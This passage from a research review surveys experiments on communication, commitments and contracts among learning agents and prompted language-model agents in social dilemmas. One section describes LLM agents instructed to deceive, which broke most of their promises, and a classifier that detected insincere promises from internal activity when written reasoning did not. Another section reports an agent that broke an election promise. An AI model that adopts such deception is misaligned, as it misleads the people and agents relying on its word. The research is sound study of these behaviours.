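Switching off negotiation in RICE-N removes both the messages and the mask, so the comparison can't show which mattered. Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation*, kept the messages the same and varied only the penalty for breaking a commitment. They simulated four identical countries over 70 years. Each year, every country tells each of the others how much effort it promises to put into cutting methane and how much it requests from them, choosing 0, 0.5 or 1 for each. The countries accept or reject these proposals and then act. A country may do less than it agreed to, but it incurs a fixed penalty each year it does so.

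This game does contain a temptation to free-ride. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues programmed all four countries to make an equal effort and then had one of them cut its effort by about a third. At a medium level of climate damage, that country's total reward rose from −21.78 to −21.69, while each of the other three fell to −21.87. (Rewards are negative because they consist entirely of costs.)

They then trained the agents three times at each level of the penalty:

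| Penalty | Combined reward, before penalties | Peak warming | Average effort agreed, per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −89.5 to −88.2 | 1.54 to 1.56°C | Not reported |
| Low | −85.9 to −85.1 | 1.47 to 1.48°C | 0.11 to 0.68 |
| Medium | −85.6 to −85.3 | 1.47°C | 0.19 to 0.83 |
| High | −88.5 to −85.7 | 1.47 to 1.48°C | 0 to 0.32 |
| Programmed equal effort | −87.1 | 1.51°C | – |

With no penalty, proposals are cheap talk, and the agents did worse than the programmed countries. Yet conditions were close to ideal for cheap talk to work. The agents met 70 times, had memory, weighted next year's rewards almost as heavily as this year's, and could see one another's emissions and commitments. In theory, they could have agreed on a level of effort and punished any agent that fell short. The experiment had no comparison group of agents without messages, so unenforced proposals may still have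 helped a little.

Even the low penalty lifted the agents above the equal-effort benchmark. They broke between 5 and 15 of 69 commitments and paid 0.05 to 0.15 in total, or about 0.01 per violation. This was well above the programmed free-rider's average gain of little more than 0.001 a year (0.09 over 70 years). Under the medium penalty, the agents broke no commitments.

The high penalty made agents avoid ambitious commitments. Learning agents try out actions at random and sometimes break a commitment by accident, and a large penalty for these accidents probably teaches them not to commit to much. Perfectly rational agents who meant to keep their word would never incur the penalty, so its size wouldn't affect what they committed to.

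Peak warming doesn't fit this account, because it was as low under the high penalty as under the medium one, even though the agents had agreed to much smaller cuts. Something besides the agreed cuts must have kept temperatures down in those runs, perhaps the agents' efforts on energy and land use, which the agreements did not cover. The cause is hard to identify with only three runs per penalty, and Moll-Elsborg and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept.

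### Offers backed by goods

An offer can also be believable without any rule about future conduct if the agent making it already holds what it is offering. The AI-Economist's order book works this way, and so does the trading system in *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Johanson, Hughes and colleagues, 2022). Agents in that simulation gather apples and bananas, and some are better at gathering the fruit they like less. An agent can offer a number of apples for a number of bananas, or the reverse. If another agent nearby makes the matching offer and both have enough fruit, the simulation swaps the goods.

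The simulation has no money or fixed prices, so the agents had to learn what to ask for, and they did. When the researchers made one fruit scarcer or more desirable, production, consumption and prices moved in the directions expected from textbook economics. When a fruit was plentiful in one part of the map and scarce in another, its price differed between the two, and some agents learned to buy it where the price was low and carry it to where the price was high.

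These agents found terms that suited both sides without needing to trust each other. Cao and colleagues' selfish negotiators, who could send only non-binding symbols, had failed to find such terms. But a simultaneous swap, like the order book, prevents a dilemma instead of resolving one, and it works only for things an agent can own. In Harvest, nobody owns an uneaten apple, so an agent that leaves it on the tree has nothing to trade for its neighbours' restraint. To trade restraint itself, agents need agreements about what they will do later.

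### Contracts that move rewards

Christoffersen, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL*, let agents make agreements of this kind. A contract is a rule, fixed before play, that moves reward between agents depending on what they do. One agent proposes it and the others accept or refuse. If they all accept, agent i receives

rᵢ + θᵢ(s, a), with Σᵢ θᵢ(s, a) = 0,

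where rᵢ is its ordinary reward and θᵢ is the transfer it gets when the agents take actions a in state s of the world. The transfers add up to zero, so a contract never creates reward. If anyone refuses, the agents play the original game.

Take the earlier prisoner's dilemma, which pays 8 each for mutual cooperation, 4 each for mutual defection, and 12 and 0 when only one player defects. Suppose A proposes that anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay the cooperator 5 points. If B accepts, the game becomes:

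| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 8, 8 | 5, 7 |
| **A defects** | 7, 5 | 4, 4 |

Each player now earns one more point by cooperating, whatever the other does. Any payment above 4 would have this effect, because a player gains 4 by defecting in the original game. B accepts the contract because it expects 8 with it and 4 without it. Neither player ends up having to pay.

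Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if all agents can observe the full state of the game and the range of possible contracts is rich enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximises the agents' total reward. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if each agent's plan remains the best choice at every point in the game, including points the agents never expect to reach.

The argument is roughly that the proposer profits from making the total payoff as large as possible. If a contract led to less than the maximum, the proposer could replace it with one that reached the maximum, give the others slightly more than before and keep the rest. Cheap talk, by contrast, always has a babbling equilibrium, in which messages carry no information and are ignored.

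Without the requirement of subgame perfection, mutual defection can also be an equilibrium. Suppose B plans to refuse every contract, so A proposes nothing useful and both defect. Neither gains by changing plans alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. It isn't subgame-perfect, because B would do better to accept the contract above if A proposed it.

The theorem guarantees a large total but not a fair division, so each agent's share depends heavily on who gets to propose. Since B gets only 4 points by refusing, A can demand almost the whole gain. Suppose A proposes that B pay 3.9 points if both cooperate, that B pay 9 for defecting alone, and that A pay 1 for defecting alone. A then does best to cooperate whatever B does. Given that, B gets 4.1 by cooperating and 3 by defecting, so both cooperate and A finishes with 11.9.

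Requiring unanimous acceptance also removes the incentive to free-ride in the example of the 27 regions, because a region that refuses cancels the agreement for everyone and gets 0 instead of 26. But this depends on a refusal ruling out any further agreement. If the other 26 regions could make a new agreement among themselves, each would gain 26 − 3 = 23, so they probably would, and the region that refused could then free-ride.

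### Learning to use contracts

The proof assumes players who reason ahead, so agents trained by trial and error may never reach the equilibria it describes. An agent cannot judge a contract until it has learned how everyone would behave under it. Early in training, most proposals are random and many would hurt an agent that accepted them, so agents may learn to refuse everything. The proposer then cannot learn which contracts are good. This resembles the deadlock in which a listener ignores symbols because they do not yet carry information.

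The journal version of the work, *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024), addresses this with a training method that borrows from multi-objective reinforcement learning, where agents learn to act well under many combinations of goals. This approach suits contracts because each one gives the agents different rewards.

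The contract experiments used single-move games, including a public-good game, and longer games, which were versions of Harvest and Cleanup and a traffic game called Emergency Merge, in which cars can make way for an ambulance. Selfish agents achieved more for the group when they could make contracts. These experiments address whether agreements resolve a dilemma more directly than the RICE-N results do, because the games reward selfish play and the agents can turn a contract down.

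A contract also has to fit the game. In Cleanup, it could pay an agent for cleaning the river and charge the others for it; in Harvest, it could charge an agent for eating apples where few are left. A designer who offers only contracts of one such form has already worked out much of the solution, and the agents only have to agree on the size of the payment. Haupt and colleagues prove that a richer range of contracts leads to higher welfare in equilibrium, even when agents see only part of the world, but it also gives the agents more contracts to search through. In the prisoner's dilemma, a single payment with ten possible sizes makes ten contracts, while a separate payment of this kind for each of the four outcomes makes 10,000.

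### Whether enforcement assumes the problem away

Critics can fairly object that these experiments assume the solution, since an environment that enforces agreements removes the main difficulty of a social dilemma. Renting and colleagues make this point about masking, since no outside power can force states to keep their agreements. They would prefer that the other states make defection unattractive. Enforcement is then itself a public good, because punishing defectors burdens those who do it but benefits everyone, including those who didn't help. In all of these simulations, the program enforces agreements without requiring anything from the agents and never makes a mistake about who broke them.

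The reply is that many real economies have courts, deposits and escrow accounts, and that people still have to find terms worth enforcing. This is a good defence of using formal contracts to model firms that share a legal system, but a weaker one for climate treaties. Moll-Elsborg and colleagues point out that the Paris Agreement relies on transparency, reputation and reciprocity instead of central sanctions.

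Enforcement also leaves more of the dilemma in place than the objection implies. Agents can still free-ride by refusing to sign, as the 27 regions could, or commit to very little, as the four countries did under the high penalty. An experimenter can check whether agents have learned to overcome this by comparing trained agents with untrained ones under the same rules. The trained agents should do better if they have learned to propose and accept good terms, but they did worse in the bilateral version of RICE-N that Renting and colleagues examined.

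## Agents that talk in ordinary language

Agents built on large language models start with a shared language, learned from human writing along with a good deal about bargaining, fairness and promises. This makes them unlikely to get stuck in babbling, but they can still gain by misleading each other.

In most of the experiments, researchers only prompt the model. They describe the game, state a goal and let the model's answers determine its moves. Unlike a reinforcement-learning agent in training, the model doesn't change when it loses points, although it may react to the record of past rounds in its prompt. If such agents keep their promises, they may be imitating people rather than responding to incentives. Of the agents described below, only those in Dizaji's version of the AI-Economist and the households in a system called LAMP were trained by reward inside the game.

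### Fishing with and without conversation

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, the best-known commons experiment with language models. Five prompted agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, learn what everyone caught, and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, but if the stock falls below 5 tons, nobody can fish again. From a full lake, the group can therefore take 50 tons a month indefinitely, or 10 per agent. Two other versions keep the same arithmetic but replace the fish with grass on a pasture or clean water in a river.

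Each agent's stated goal is to maximise its own long-run income, which gives it a reason to overfish. Suppose one agent takes 20 tons and the other four take 10 each. The 40 tons left in the lake grow to 80, so to restore the stock the group can catch only 30 tons the next month, 20 fewer than usual. If all five share that loss equally, the overfisher gains 10 tons now and loses 4 later, so overfishing would lower its income only if the others reacted to it.

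Piatti and colleagues ran each model 15 times, five times in each version, for up to 12 months:

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months survived | Average total per agent (maximum 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 of 15 | 9.3 | 66 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 of 15 | 6.9 | 59 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 of 15 | 6.6 | 62 |
| Qwen-110B | 3 of 15 | 4.5 | 36 |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 15 | 3.9 | 32 |
| Eight weaker models | None | 1.0 to 1.8 | 20 to 24 |

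These models date from 2024 or earlier, so their survival rates are a poor guide to how current models would perform. A 2025 replication, *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, largely reproduced the results on model size and extended the tests to newer models.

Talking could not help the weakest models. Four of them, including Llama-3-70B and Claude 3 Haiku, used up the whole resource in the first month of every run, before the first conversation.

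Piatti and colleagues then removed the conversation for the four models that had survived in more than a tenth of their runs. Without it, agents overused the resource by 22 per cent. This measure counts how often agents took more than the sustainable amount, so it doesn't translate directly into tons of fish or months of survival. The researchers chose these four models because they had done well with conversation, and if some of that success was luck, the comparison slightly exaggerates the effect of talk. Still, this is a direct test with the same agents in the same game, and they overused the resource less when they could talk.

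### What the agents gained from talking

In most conversations, the agents agreed on a limit per person at or below the sustainable level. Piatti and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo sort the messages, and it classed 54 per cent as negotiation, 45 per cent as information and only 1 per cent as excuses or punishment. People in the token game also used the chat to plan together, but they scolded free-riders too. GovSim's agents had a hint, since their instructions described the conversation as a chance to negotiate and persuade the others. Agents trained in Harvest or Cleanup get no such advice.

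The conversations may have helped mainly because the agents were bad at working out the sustainable limit alone. When Piatti and colleagues tested the models individually, none chose a sustainable harvest in more than 30 per cent of the problems. In another experiment, the agents could still talk, but the researchers also added a sentence to each agent's memory stating the most it could take without shrinking the stock if everyone took the same amount. Groups survived four months longer on average, although the sentence didn't change anyone's payoffs.

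This differs from Koessler and colleagues' public-good experiment, in which information alone had no reliable effect on people. But the sentence does more than inform. It also prompts each agent to ask what would happen if everyone did the same, which is a familiar form of moral reasoning. An experimenter could give the sentence to agents that cannot talk to measure how much of the benefit of talk comes from calculation. If they did as well as agents that can talk, the conversation would have served mainly to work out the limit.

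Agreements were fragile when one agent had a different goal. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents settle into a routine for three months, then added a fifth with instructions to maximise its own profit and disregard the others' welfare. The share of runs that lasted all 12 months fell from 53 to 33 per cent, and the harvest was divided much less equally. In one successful run, the newcomer took a large amount in its first month and cut back after the others talked to it. The group could enforce its agreements only by talking or by overharvesting in return.

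### Newer models that cannot talk

Two 2026 studies show that groups of newer models still have problems that talk might solve. The models had no way to communicate, so the studies can't show what effect talk would have.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, prompted Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three social dilemmas. Each model first described a strategy in words and then turned it into a program, which played the game. The researchers requested a selfish strategy in half of the prompts and one that served the group in the other half. The only input to each program was the number of players who had cooperated in the previous round. Because running the programs required no further calls to the models, the researchers could test groups of up to 256 players.

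They also simulated 512 users who could switch to a model and attitude that had earned somebody else more. The table shows the group's total payoff after 2,000 rounds of imitation, on a scale from the lowest possible total (0 per cent) to the highest (100 per cent):

| | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public good | 65% | 4% |
| Disaster that half the group must pay to prevent | 57% | 23% |
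| Common-pool resource | 91% | 15% |

In groups of 64, between 81 and 91 per cent of users ended up with selfish agents. Willis and colleagues explain that small groups sometimes consist entirely of cooperators, which do so well that others copy them. In the public-good game, the temptation not to contribute is also greater in large groups. A contributor gives up one point and gets back 2/n points in a group of n, which is half a point in a group of 4 but only 0.03 in a group of 64.

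The disaster game shows most clearly what conversation could add. The group does best if exactly half of its members contribute, but silent agents have no good way to settle which half. When most agents had group-minded strategies, too many contributed. Willis and colleagues suggest communication channels as one possible remedy for the poor results in large groups, but they did not test any.

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of one model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3) share an energy reserve for 24 rounds. Each prompted agent tried to keep its own electricity running. The reserve regrew fastest when half full, like the tokens in the experiments with people. The researchers kept demand at 11 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per round and varied the speed of regrowth.

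When the reserve could replace 11 kWh or more per round, all three models preserved it almost perfectly. When it could replace at most 9.2 kWh, 29 of 30 runs practically emptied it. Ignoring wear on the storage, the shortfall was only 1.8 kWh per round, which the agents could have covered if each had cut less than half a kWh from the 10 kWh it used a night. Longer reasoning greatly improved the result for Gemini but not for GPT or Grok.

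These agents did not need to be altruistic to save the reserve. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that self-interested users would preserve it if they gave each round 95 per cent of the weight of the one before. The agents behaved more like users who gave each round about 90 per cent. They may have planned badly, misunderstood the regrowth or failed to coordinate, and the experiment doesn't distinguish these causes. Conversation might help with any of them, as it did in GovSim, but the agents in this experiment couldn't start one.

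### When one of the speakers is a liar

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, compared talk with silence and found that the effect of talk depends on which kinds of agent are talking and on whether the others can withhold cooperation from one that cheats. All the agents were prompted copies of Gemma-3-12B, a fairly small open model. A neutral agent's only aim was to maximise its payoff. A benevolent agent was also told not to deceive or exploit anyone, and a deceptive agent was told to mislead others for its own benefit.

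Pairs of agents played 30 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They believed each round had a 70 per cent chance of being followed by another, which is enough for grim trigger or tit-for-tat to sustain cooperation. But the program reversed one move in ten at random, and an agent could not tell whether its partner had defected deliberately.

Without messages, two neutral agents could fall into a cycle of retaliation after a single defection and never recover. Messages let an agent explain a defection or announce a return to cooperation. With messages, neutral agents cooperated again after mutual defection 22 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent without them, and honest pairs earned more. Neutral agents broke about 1 per cent of their promises to cooperate and benevolent agents broke none, so the messages deserved some trust. Talk has a use here that it doesn't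 have in the one-shot game, because the players want to cooperate but keep misreading each other.

Deceptive agents broke 84 per cent of their promises, and their partners soon stopped cooperating. Tirapongprasert and colleagues used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which types of agent that earn more than average become more common. Deceptive agents died out when agents could send messages, but without messages they could take over and remain dominant in 26 per cent of the simulations.

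The opposite happened in a public-good game modelled on Cleanup. Each round, four agents choose between cleaning and harvesting. Pollution rises by 8 units a round and each cleaner removes 4, so on average two must clean to keep it from rising. Those who harvest divide the apples equally, and cleaners get none. The table gives the average payoff per round, first in silence and then with public messages:

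| Group | Odd one out | Each of the other three | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| One deceptive, three benevolent | 3.8 → 7.1 | 2.1 → 1.4 | 10.2 → 11.3 |
| One deceptive, three neutral | 3.9 → 7.9 | 2.0 → 1.2 | 10.0 → 11.5 |
| One neutral, three benevolent | 4.0 → 1.5 | 1.7 → 2.4 | 9.2 → 8.7 |
| One benevolent, three neutral | 2.0 → 2.2 | 2.5 → 2.1 | 9.4 → 8.4 |

Exchanging messages nearly doubled the deceiver's payoff and reduced everyone else's. The deceiver had promised to clean in 43 per cent of the rounds in which it harvested. The other agents could see its past moves, but they cleaned more often with messages than without. They could not punish only the deceiver, because a cleaner river benefits everybody who harvests. In the prisoner's dilemma, a deceived partner could punish the deceiver by defecting.

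The total payoff rose in the groups with a deceiver because the deceiver almost always harvested, so no apples went to waste. The rise is not a sign of better cooperation. Harvesters share the same apples however many of them there are, so the total is as high with one harvester and three cleaners as with two of each. The group loses only if pollution gets too high or nobody harvests.

This also explains how talk could harm groups without a deceiver. Members of these groups cleaned too much and left apples uneaten. If four agents each clean three quarters of the time without coordinating, all four clean at once in about 32 per cent of rounds. Apparently the agents in these groups could promise to clean but did not organise a rota. They could have avoided the problem by taking turns, as Danassis and colleagues' fishing agents learned to do with a shared clock and no language.

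The deceivers were instructed to lie, so the experiment shows how much damage a liar can do but not how often agents would lie unprompted. It covers only one model, and others may be less trusting. In Orzan and colleagues' experiment, an informed agent also exploited its partner, but training had rewarded the partner for reacting to messages. Gemma trusted messages without such a reward, probably because of its earlier training on human language.

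Tirapongprasert and colleagues also found that a classifier reading the deceptive agents' internal activity could separate promises the agents meant to keep from those they meant to break. The agents' written reasoning was no help in telling them apart. The classifier result is limited because the researchers recorded the activity as the model stated its chosen move, and because only 25 of the 1,261 promises were sincere.

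### Public statements in a simulated economy

LAMP combines a prompted language model with a policy trained by reward. Ma, Mi and colleagues (2025), in *Think, Speak, Decide*, tested it in TaxAI, an economic simulation in which households choose how much to save and work while a government sets taxes. At intervals, or after a sudden change in the economy, the language model turns the latest figures into a news report. It then does three things for each household:

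1. It reasons privately about the news and the household's own wealth and productivity.
2. At the longer intervals, it drafts three public statements, and a small network picks one to broadcast.
3. It reads the other households' statements, guesses how rich each speaker is, rates how far to trust them and writes a short reflection.

The program converts the private reasoning and the reflection into a few numbers, which the household's policy receives along with the economic data. Training by reward adjusts the policy but leaves the language model unchanged.

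Ma and colleagues report that households earned 63.5 per cent more reward with LAMP than with learning alone. The other results put this figure in perspective:

| Method | Average household reward |
|---|---|
| LAMP | 8.52 |
| LAMP without the speaking part | 8.42 |
| LAMP without long-term news and reasoning | 5.31 |
| Fixed economic rule | 7.60 |
| Best method using only a prompted language model | 7.44 |
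| Random choices | 6.53 |
| Learning alone (MADDPG) | 5.21 |

The learning method behind the 63.5 per cent figure did worse than choosing at random. When Ma and colleagues replaced it with MAPPO, a multi-agent form of PPO, MAPPO alone reached 8.61 and LAMP with MAPPO reached 8.67, a gain of less than 1 per cent.

Talk contributed little even to the larger gain. Removing LAMP's speaking component lowered the reward by about 1 per cent, less than the standard deviation of LAMP's results. Households without it worked 71 per cent more and consumed 41 per cent more. Ma and colleagues conclude that communication saves effort, but the reward already subtracts a penalty for work and adds the benefit of consumption, so these households were almost as well off.

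The economy also wasn't designed as a social dilemma, and Ma and colleagues did not test whether a household could gain at the others' expense. Many of the households' statements would have had little effect anyway. Some called for a higher minimum wage or more progressive taxes, but the government's policy received only economic figures, not the statements. A household also could not offer to do something in return for another household's action, unless its policy learned to do this from a few numbers summarising a reflection.

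### The same economy with trained and prompted agents

After the naming experiment, Dizaji built two versions of one economy. In both, six agents gather or trade three materials, and build and trade houses. Three agents are experts, and the other three can buy building skill from them. One version extends the AI-Economist and uses agents trained by reward. The other uses Concordia, a framework for simulations with language models. Language models prompted to play characters such as Alice and Bob describe what they want to do, and another language model, the game master, decides what happens.

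Dizaji compared the three governing systems from the naming experiment. Trained agents did the most building relative to trading under the Semi-Libertarian/Utilitarian system, in which agents vote on materials and the planner carries out the result. Prompted agents built more houses and traded more skill under the Full-Utilitarian system when the game master's goal was to maximise equality, but built and traded more of everything under the Full-Libertarian system when the goal was to maximise productivity.

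The results from the two versions therefore differ on which government encourages building, although the versions measure it somewhat differently. The result for trained agents is a ratio of building to trading, while the results for prompted agents are amounts of each activity. The physical rules also differ, since fixed code runs the AI-Economist and a language model interprets each action in Concordia. Dizaji presents the comparison as exploratory.

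Comparing prompted agents with trained agents is of little use for studying communication, because they differ in far more than their ability to talk. In Concordia, agents also use language to act, so the economy would stop if they couldn't use language at all. To isolate the effect of talk, an experimenter would have to let the agents describe their actions to the game master but not speak to one another.

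### Checking promises against the record

An agent can promise a loan or a job that it never delivers, so conversations alone are a poor record of what agents agreed and did. In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) compared agents' messages with the actions that followed. They ran 24 simulated worlds, each with six prompted agents built on GPT or DeepSeek models. Each agent started with 38 units of energy, lost 3 a day plus a little for each model call, and normally dropped out when it had none left. It could earn 14, 22 or 34 units by solving one of three cybersecurity tasks available each day. In most worlds, an elected agent assigned the tasks.

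The agents had no instructions to trade or bargain, but they could send messages, vote and give each other energy. Some made loans, and some candidates promised tasks to agents that would vote for them. Because the voter has to vote before receiving the task, the winner may be tempted to give it to another agent. The voter's main protection is being able to vote against the winner in the next election.

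A search of the text alone found 169 possible promises, but many were requests or hypothetical remarks. Across all the worlds, 54 promises met a stricter standard, which required them to name the candidate, the recipient, the task and the election. The agents fulfilled 15 of these and clearly broke two. In one of the two cases, a candidate offered another agent a task in return for its support, won, and gave the tasks to three others. It later admitted in a message that it had broken its promise.

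The agents kept 15 promises and broke two, but these counts may overstate their reliability. A promise counted as kept if the promised assignment followed. It counted as broken only if the candidate won, controlled the tasks, assigned all of them and withheld the promised one even though the recipient had met every condition. The other 37 promises counted as neither, for example because the candidate lost.

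Promises also became more common when less was at stake. In four worlds, Zhang and Shang still displayed energy balances but let agents continue whatever their balance was. The agents made only one energy transfer in these worlds, compared with 41 in the matching worlds where energy mattered. Yet they made 36 of the 54 promises there and kept competing for the tasks. The whole increase came from the DeepSeek agents, so models seem to differ in how readily they make promises.

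Zhang and Shang never tested the agents without messages, so their results don't show whether talk made the agents better off. In a separate world with messages, elections and transfers but no tasks that earned energy, talk was not enough to produce an exchange. The agents sent 83 messages and transferred nothing.

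## Experiments that compare people with learning agents

In the closest comparisons, people and learning agents play the same game, and experimenters change the same rule for both. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) does this with the game Cleanup. It varies which players are recognisable rather than who can speak, so its results bear on communication only indirectly. Two other experiments varied who could talk. In both, people played repeated games with each other and with a machine, which was a learning algorithm in one experiment and a language model in the other.

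### Visible and anonymous players in Cleanup

McKee and colleagues recruited 120 people in London and put them in groups of five. After some tutorials, each group played 14 episodes for money, each about two minutes long. In seven episodes, every player had a different colour, and bars on the screen showed how much each had recently cleaned. In the other seven, a player's four groupmates looked alike, and only the player's own bar appeared. Half the groups started with each version.

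The researchers also trained 120 reinforcement-learning agents for each version and tested them in groups of five. Each agent had its own network and practised for 100 million time steps, or about 100,000 episodes. The people had only the tutorials for practice, and their groups did not noticeably improve during the session.

People had an incentive to free-ride in the game. McKee and colleagues counted anyone who cleaned for at least 76 steps in an episode as a cooperator. When all five players cooperated, they averaged 372 apples each, but a lone free-rider among four cooperators averaged 466. When nobody cooperated, players averaged 110, and a lone cooperator averaged 150. Players therefore did better by cleaning if nobody else did, which makes the game more like chicken than like a prisoner's dilemma. However, players chose their own roles, so some of these differences may reflect skill.

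Both people and agents cleaned more, and earned more, when they could identify one another:

| | People, anonymous | People, identifiable | Agents, anonymous | Agents, identifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group's return in points | 982 | 1,227 | 339 | 604 |
| Group's cleaning in steps | 337 | 396 | 299 | 422 |
| Turn-taking score (0 to 1) | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

Points are not directly comparable between people and agents, because the people's episodes had twice as many time steps and their apples grew back faster. The relative changes are more informative. Returns were 78 per cent higher for agents when they were identifiable than when they were anonymous, but only 25 per cent higher for people. McKee and colleagues write that anonymous human groups failed to organise, yet those groups still did 85 per cent as much cleaning and earned 80 per cent as much as identifiable groups.

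They also conclude that people and agents both solved the problem by taking turns. The turn-taking score is 0 if one player makes every visit to the river, 1 if all five go in strict rotation, and about 0.59 if each visitor is picked at random. The identifiable agents scored much higher than 0.59, so they had probably learned some kind of rota. The people's scores were close to chance in both versions. They may have shared the work slightly more evenly when they were visible, without rotating.

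### A reward for keeping up with the group

The agents had an addition to their reward that made them care about their record. Besides the points from the game, each agent received

−α × max(c̄ − c, 0) − β × max(c − c̄, 0),

where c is the agent's own recent cleaning and c̄ is the group average. With α at about 2.7 and β at about 0.18, falling behind the average cost 15 times as much as getting ahead of it by the same amount. The record was short. An act of cleaning lost half its weight in 23 steps and 95 per cent in 100, a tenth of an episode.

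McKee and colleagues report no results for agents trained without this reward. Guo and colleagues' selfish learners earned nothing in Cleanup, so McKee and colleagues' agents probably needed some added reward.

The added reward helps cleaning spread, although agents don't receive it for cleaning itself. If nobody cleans, everyone is at the average and the penalty is zero. But suppose one agent's recent cleaning rises to 5 while the other four stay at 0, making the average 1. The cleaner is 4 above the average and loses about 0.7, while each of the others is 1 below and loses 2.7, which they can reduce by cleaning too.

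To calculate this reward, an agent needs to know only the group's average, not who did the cleaning. The agents may therefore have responded to better information about the group's total effort rather than to the identities of its members. The same may be true of the people, because the colours and the bars changed together. In a questionnaire, 94 per cent of them said they had paid attention to the five bars.

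Anonymity also changed what the agents were learning to maximise. In the anonymous version, the program calculated the penalty without counting the cleaning of any agent more than nine squares away. The people's pay followed the same rule in both versions.

### What the 2025 follow-up changed

Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) present the same experiment and figures again in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, but interpret them more cautiously. They do not claim that reputation makes people cooperate, and they accept that a different model might fit just as well. They also acknowledge that the agents did not discover the norm of cleaning, because the designers decided that cleaning was what counted. They describe the agents' anonymous version differently too, as adding noise to the information about cleaning instead of limiting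 its range. They do not soften the claim about people, however, and write that anonymity "destroys" cooperation, which is too strong for a 20 per cent drop in returns.

Hughes and colleagues also argue that the added reward does not act as a taste for altruism, because by the end of training it was small compared with the reward from apples. They think it nudges the group into trying behaviour that it would otherwise never discover. This may be right, but the added reward's small size at the end of training is weak evidence for it. If a fine deters everybody, nobody pays it, but people may still break the rule once the fine is gone. The researchers could test their explanation by removing the added reward after the agents had learned to clean and then continuing the training. If it was only a nudge, the agents should keep cleaning.

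The follow-up offers an explanation for why agents rotate instead of dividing the river into territories. When a cleaner returns to the orchard, pollution soon builds up and apples become scarce, so the others can learn to treat a departure as a cue to start cleaning. Territories are harder to discover because five agents moving at random will almost never keep to five separate areas long enough to learn that doing so benefits them. People in the token game often chose private plots, but they could propose them in the chat. The two games differ in many ways, so the contrast is only suggestive, but talk may be most useful for finding arrangements that trial and error is unlikely to produce.

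### A learning algorithm with ready-made phrases

Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, gave people and a learning algorithm, S#, the same chance to send messages from a fixed list before each round. S# chooses among ready-made strategies, including several that cooperate and punish defection. It keeps those that could earn at least a target payoff based on its experience, and favours those that fit its partner's latest proposal. Each strategy comes with phrases that describe what S# is about to do.

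In the final study, 66 volunteers played three repeated games, including chicken and a prisoner's dilemma, without knowing whether their partner was a person. Talk doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. Without talk, S# often failed to cooperate with people, a problem that *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* starts from. Two copies of S# cooperated about as often without talk as people did with it, and even more often when they could exchange messages.

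Crandall and colleagues attribute the advantage of the S# pairs partly to honesty and partly to loyalty. S# usually did what it had announced and rarely deviated once cooperation was established. Many people broke some of their promises. Many also abandoned cooperation that was working, which nearly always lowered their own earnings. The researchers estimate that pairs of people would have cooperated almost as often as pairs of S# if they had been as honest and loyal as S#. This estimate holds all their other behaviour fixed, although people might also have spoken and acted differently with more reliable partners.

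S# is good evidence that cheap talk can work between a person and a learning algorithm in a repeated game. Its designers supplied the vocabulary, the cooperative strategies and the link between words and plans, so it does not show that agents would learn to talk this way themselves.

### People who talk to a language model

In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people at two British universities play a repeated prisoner's dilemma between March and June 2026. Most knowingly played against GPT-5.2, a prompted language model that did not learn from its payoffs, and the rest played against another person. Mutual cooperation paid 30 points each and mutual defection 17, while a lone defector got 37 and the other player nothing. After every round, the game had an 80 per cent chance of continuing, above the 35 per cent needed for grim trigger to sustain cooperation.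 Everyone played seven games, each with a new partner or a reset copy of the model.

The table shows how often the participants themselves cooperated and the estimated share whose moves fitted each of four strategies. The remaining participants' moves fitted two other strategies.

| Partner and talk | Cooperation | Always defect | Always cooperate | Tit-for-tat | Grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
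| AI, no talk | 49% | 40% | 6% | 9% | 40% |
| AI, before the first round | 84% | 2% | 14% | 8% | 56% |
| AI, before every round | 85% | 6% | 40% | 0% | 12% |
| Person, before every round | 76% | 5% | 15% | 40% | 28% |

When people played with GPT-5.2, a single conversation raised cooperation by 35 percentage points, and further conversations added almost nothing. In an earlier experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler with the same nominal payoffs, people played each other, and talking every round raised cooperation by another 11 points. Those players saw each other's moves with occasional errors, so they had more misunderstandings to clear up. People also had little need to restore cooperation with GPT-5.2, because it opened by cooperating in about nine games out of ten or more. When cooperation did break down, the person had usually defected first.

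Participants seem to have reciprocated with people and cooperated unconditionally with the AI. However, until somebody defects, a player who always cooperates makes the same moves as one who follows tit-for-tat or grim trigger. When participants could communicate with the AI, fewer than one round in six came after a defection, so many who appeared to cooperate unconditionally might have retaliated if their partner had defected.

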